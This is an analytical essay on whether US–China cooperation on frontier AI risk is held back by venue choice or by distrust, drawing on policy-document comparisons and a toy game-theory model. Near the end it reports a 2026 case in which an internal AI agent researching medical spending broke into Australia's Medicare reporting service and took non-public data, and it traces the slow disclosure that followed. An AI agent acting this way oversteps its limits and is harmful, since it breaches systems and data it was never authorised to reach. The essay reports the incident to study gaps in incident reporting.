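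The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a similar case. Its contributors include Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, but their work on it commits neither government. Readers have to infer each government's attitude to the report from other statements. Michael Kratsios has dismissed existential risk, so the US government is unlikely to be enthusiastic about such a report. Chinese officials have spoken publicly about AI getting out of control, which is at least compatible with the report's subject.

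According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in their July discussion saw the two reports as one reason different forums were converging on the same issues. Both reports cover biosecurity and cyberattacks, and both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Their agreement is not fully independent, though, because Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other.

In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 policy documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments and companies. They labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, then graded how closely the two countries agreed on each topic.

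| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting a range of groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, systems that are fragile or hard to interpret | Model evaluations, attacks by testers, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure of information, liability, controls on inputs, pilot projects |

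Frontier risk falls in the middle row because the two countries share some concerns but assess them differently. Documents from both mentioned chemical and biological weapons. The Americans asked how much more a person could do with a model than with the internet alone. Chinese evaluators tended to treat hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. These are different measurements, so a model could pass one and fail the other. A Chinese standards committee included AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft, then removed them from a later one. The researchers found some concern about models evading human control in the Chinese documents, but much more in the American ones.

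That last comparison is probably out of date. Most of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's order on AI, which his successor rescinded. Since then Washington has grown less willing to discuss loss of control, and Chinese officials and institutes have discussed it more. The two governments may still agree only moderately, with China's now the more worried. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are a steadier common concern. Both remain on the American testing centre's list and came up in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with R. David Edelman about seven years of unofficial US–China talks on AI and national security.

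Agreement that a subject is important does not make work on it safe to share, and Siddiqui and colleagues did not try to measure whether sharing would be safe. One of the strongest areas of agreement they found is using AI to improve safety, for example by finding software flaws so that defenders can repair them. The UN Panel points out that attackers can use the same ability, so a government that gave its rival such a tool would also be giving it a means of attack.

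A standard form for reporting incidents reveals much less, as does general advice on protecting model weights from theft, which both countries' documents expressed concern about. The safest subjects for cooperation therefore seem to be formats, definitions and defensive practice. These are useful for warnings and for comparing test results, but neither government would learn from them how dangerous the other's newest model is.

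### The case for blaming venue choice

If experts agree this much, it is tempting to blame the lack of official cooperation on where the governments choose to meet. The argument depends on four claims:

1. Reducing frontier risk requires both powers.
2. No multilateral body that can test models includes both.
3. Venue choice, and not a deeper distrust, causes that gap.
4. Two-country talks cannot fill it.

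If all four are true, the remedy is mainly to change the institutions. For example, governments could admit China to the safety institute network or give a UN body the staff to test models.

At first sight, there is strong evidence that cooperation on frontier risk needs both the United States and China. The Panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35, while the rest of the world produced 13. The two countries together accounted for 88% of the total, so an agreement that left out either would miss a large part of the industry.

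But a country can do a good deal alone. The Panel describes how advanced models helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. This made users in both countries safer without any diplomatic negotiation. The American and British institutes also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 without China's help. Since American companies build the most capable models, American rules alone would cover the dangers that appear first.

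Thresholds and limits on frontier AI will last only if both the United States and China take part, though research and much of cyber defence can proceed without one of them. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about equal to an OpenAI model that was six months old. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and the Panel notes that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once its developer has released them. A six-month gap may be long enough to repair the most important software, but probably not to prepare hospitals and laboratories for a biological threat.

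The claim about multilateral bodies is accurate only if "can test models" means that a body's members already test them together. The network has no laboratory of its own and relies on institutes in London, Washington, Singapore and elsewhere, whose countries also belong to the ITU. The ITU lacks testing capacity now, but its membership rules do not prevent it from developing that capacity. If those countries sent the same evaluators to an ITU project with their Chinese counterparts, the ITU could test models too.

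The Panel's experts described the AI summits, the network, the joint ISO/IEC committee and several other forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a UN platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The UN created the Panel, so the Panel is not a neutral judge of this, and its report starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for such risks. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) is more cautious, noting that universal membership makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

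### Venue choice or distrust

The claim that venue choice causes the gap is the weakest of the four. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the obstacle is the rivalry itself. It says the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and at present would prefer not to regulate at all. It also says China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to secret model weights and training processes. If that is right, the two countries would fail to agree on limits whichever body they used.

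The record of the United States and China in shared venues mostly supports Chatham House's argument. Both governments sit in the UN, the ITU, the G20 and the joint ISO/IEC committee, and none of these has produced a common danger threshold. In Geneva in 2024 they met alone, with no quarrel over the venue, and achieved very little. But Chatham House describes the talks as at a "standstill", which does not fit the September 2026 agreement on incident warnings. Its point about model weights is also weaker for Chinese companies that already publish them, although they still keep much of their training process secret.

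A simple game shows how the United States and China could end up meeting separately for either of two reasons. Suppose each government decides where to negotiate an AI safety agreement. The United States prefers the network, which is willing to admit China, and China prefers the ITU. In the coordination version, both governments want an agreement, while in the refusal version the United States would rather have none. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the government receiving them.

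| Outcome | Coordination: US | Coordination: China | Refusal: US | Refusal: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the network | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both use the ITU | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| They use different venues, with no agreement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both use a third venue | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the coordination version, meeting in either place is worth 6 points in total and splitting up only 2. Each government still hopes the other will give way. Suppose there is no third venue and neither knows where the other will go. Each might then choose at random, with odds that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its own. With these payoffs, each goes to its favourite venue three times out of four. The chance that they meet is

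(3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 3/8.

The two countries choose different venues more often than not, and each can expect 1.75 points. Either would have done better by accepting the other's venue, which would have given it 2 points. A third venue solves the problem because each country gets 3 points there and would get only 1 if it left.

In the refusal version, the United States does best when it and China are in different venues. If China followed it into the network, the United States would gain by moving to the ITU, and if China followed it there, by moving back. A third venue wouldn't help, because the United States gets 2 points from an agreement there and 3 from no agreement. The two countries are in separate venues because the United States prefers no agreement, so to get an agreement, somebody has to change the payoffs, perhaps with a concession on another subject.

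A disaster could also change the payoffs. Chatham House expects that serious AI governance may emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. In the game, the United States would accept any of the three venues if having no agreement became worth 0 to it instead of 3.

The roles could also be reversed, with China as the reluctant power. That may describe China more accurately when it comes to verified limits, although neither government has seriously proposed any.

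A membership list doesn't show whether a government stayed out because it disliked the venue or because it didn't want an agreement. The best test is to offer a neutral venue. A government that objects only to the venue should accept, while one that wants no agreement should find a new objection. Other useful evidence includes what happens after critics get the procedure they asked for, and whether a government pursues the same aim in venues it controls. A state that leaves a technical group as soon as its rival joins, even though the work involves no secrets, is probably avoiding an agreement.

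Incident warnings fit the pattern of a coordination problem, in which both countries want to cooperate but disagree about where. The United States proposed a two-country channel and China accepted, although each usually prefers a different multilateral venue. The commitment required little of either country, so it does not show how either would respond to one that required more.

The United States seems reluctant to accept international AI rules whatever the venue. As G20 president, it could choose the agenda and the guests, yet it still asked other members not to create new institutions for governing AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump also told the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Since it objected in both venues, moving the talks is unlikely to remove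 the objection.

Test methods are the case where it is hardest to tell whether venue choice or something else limits cooperation. American officials have good reasons to prefer the safety institute network, and nobody appears to have offered both governments a neutral alternative. A fixed-term group on incident definitions, hosted by Singapore, could test this with little effort. If both governments sent evaluators, venue choice was probably part of the problem. If either refused to join a project that involves so few secrets, distrust or lack of interest would be a better explanation.

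### Whether two-country talks can fill the gap

Two governments can do some of the five tasks well by themselves. They can warn each other faster than a large organisation could. They could also agree on thresholds, and even on verified limits, as Washington and Moscow did for nuclear weapons. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the need to manage new kinds of risk to grow as the technology advances. The US–China AI dialogue may therefore take on more subjects.

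The dialogue may not be enough, mainly because other countries can be the victims. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into the reporting service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

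OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only nine days after the email.

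The warning took about 92 days to reach the people best placed to respond. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and at least 29 more passed before it wrote to Australia. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government.

Australia belongs to many of the relevant groups, but none had a procedure that would clearly have produced an earlier warning.

| Venue | Australia's position | Why it would probably not have warned Australia |
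|---|---|---|
| Safety institute network | Member | Shares test methods; has published no alert procedure |
| Pax Silica | Signatory | Made no commitment on incidents |
| OECD | Member | Keeps a database of incidents, not an emergency line |
| G7 | Not a member | Leaders have only discussed sharing information on incidents |
| UN Dialogue | Entitled to attend | Meets once a year and has no emergency role |
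| US–China AI dialogue | Not a party | Covers warnings between the two powers |

The United Nations played a part in the case only after the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach while attending the General Assembly in September, three months after the agent's intrusion. He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Australian officials were furious about the delay.

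Ordinary cybersecurity cooperation between allies might have worked better than any AI venue. Australia's signals intelligence agency, which investigated the breach, works closely with its American counterpart. If OpenAI had told American officials in August, they could have called their Australian counterparts the same day. That would have saved about 38 days, or somewhat more if the company knew earlier than the documents show. No diplomatic arrangement could have helped during the weeks before OpenAI found the breach.

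The case is evidence against putting the main blame on the US–China divide. The United States and Australia are close allies and meet in most of the same bodies, yet the warning still came three months late. They lacked a rule requiring the company to report quickly and a named office to receive the report. The UN Panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market will have to report serious incidents, but this agent was internal and its target was in Australia. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which could require such reports in Australia, but the government would still have to make foreign companies comply.

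The US–China channel also depends on prompt company reports. Because it connects only those two countries, a third country might not be told that an agent was attacking its networks, even after Washington and Beijing knew.

That omission would be fairly easy to fix. The two governments could promise to warn any country whose systems were affected, without sharing the technical details with everyone else. The UN Dialogue could then ask other states to name an office that receives such warnings at any hour. Its new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek common understandings on priorities before the UN reviews its digital compact in September 2027. A list of contacts would not require Washington to accept UN rules for AI. South Korea would be well placed to propose it because it also belongs to the safety institute network.
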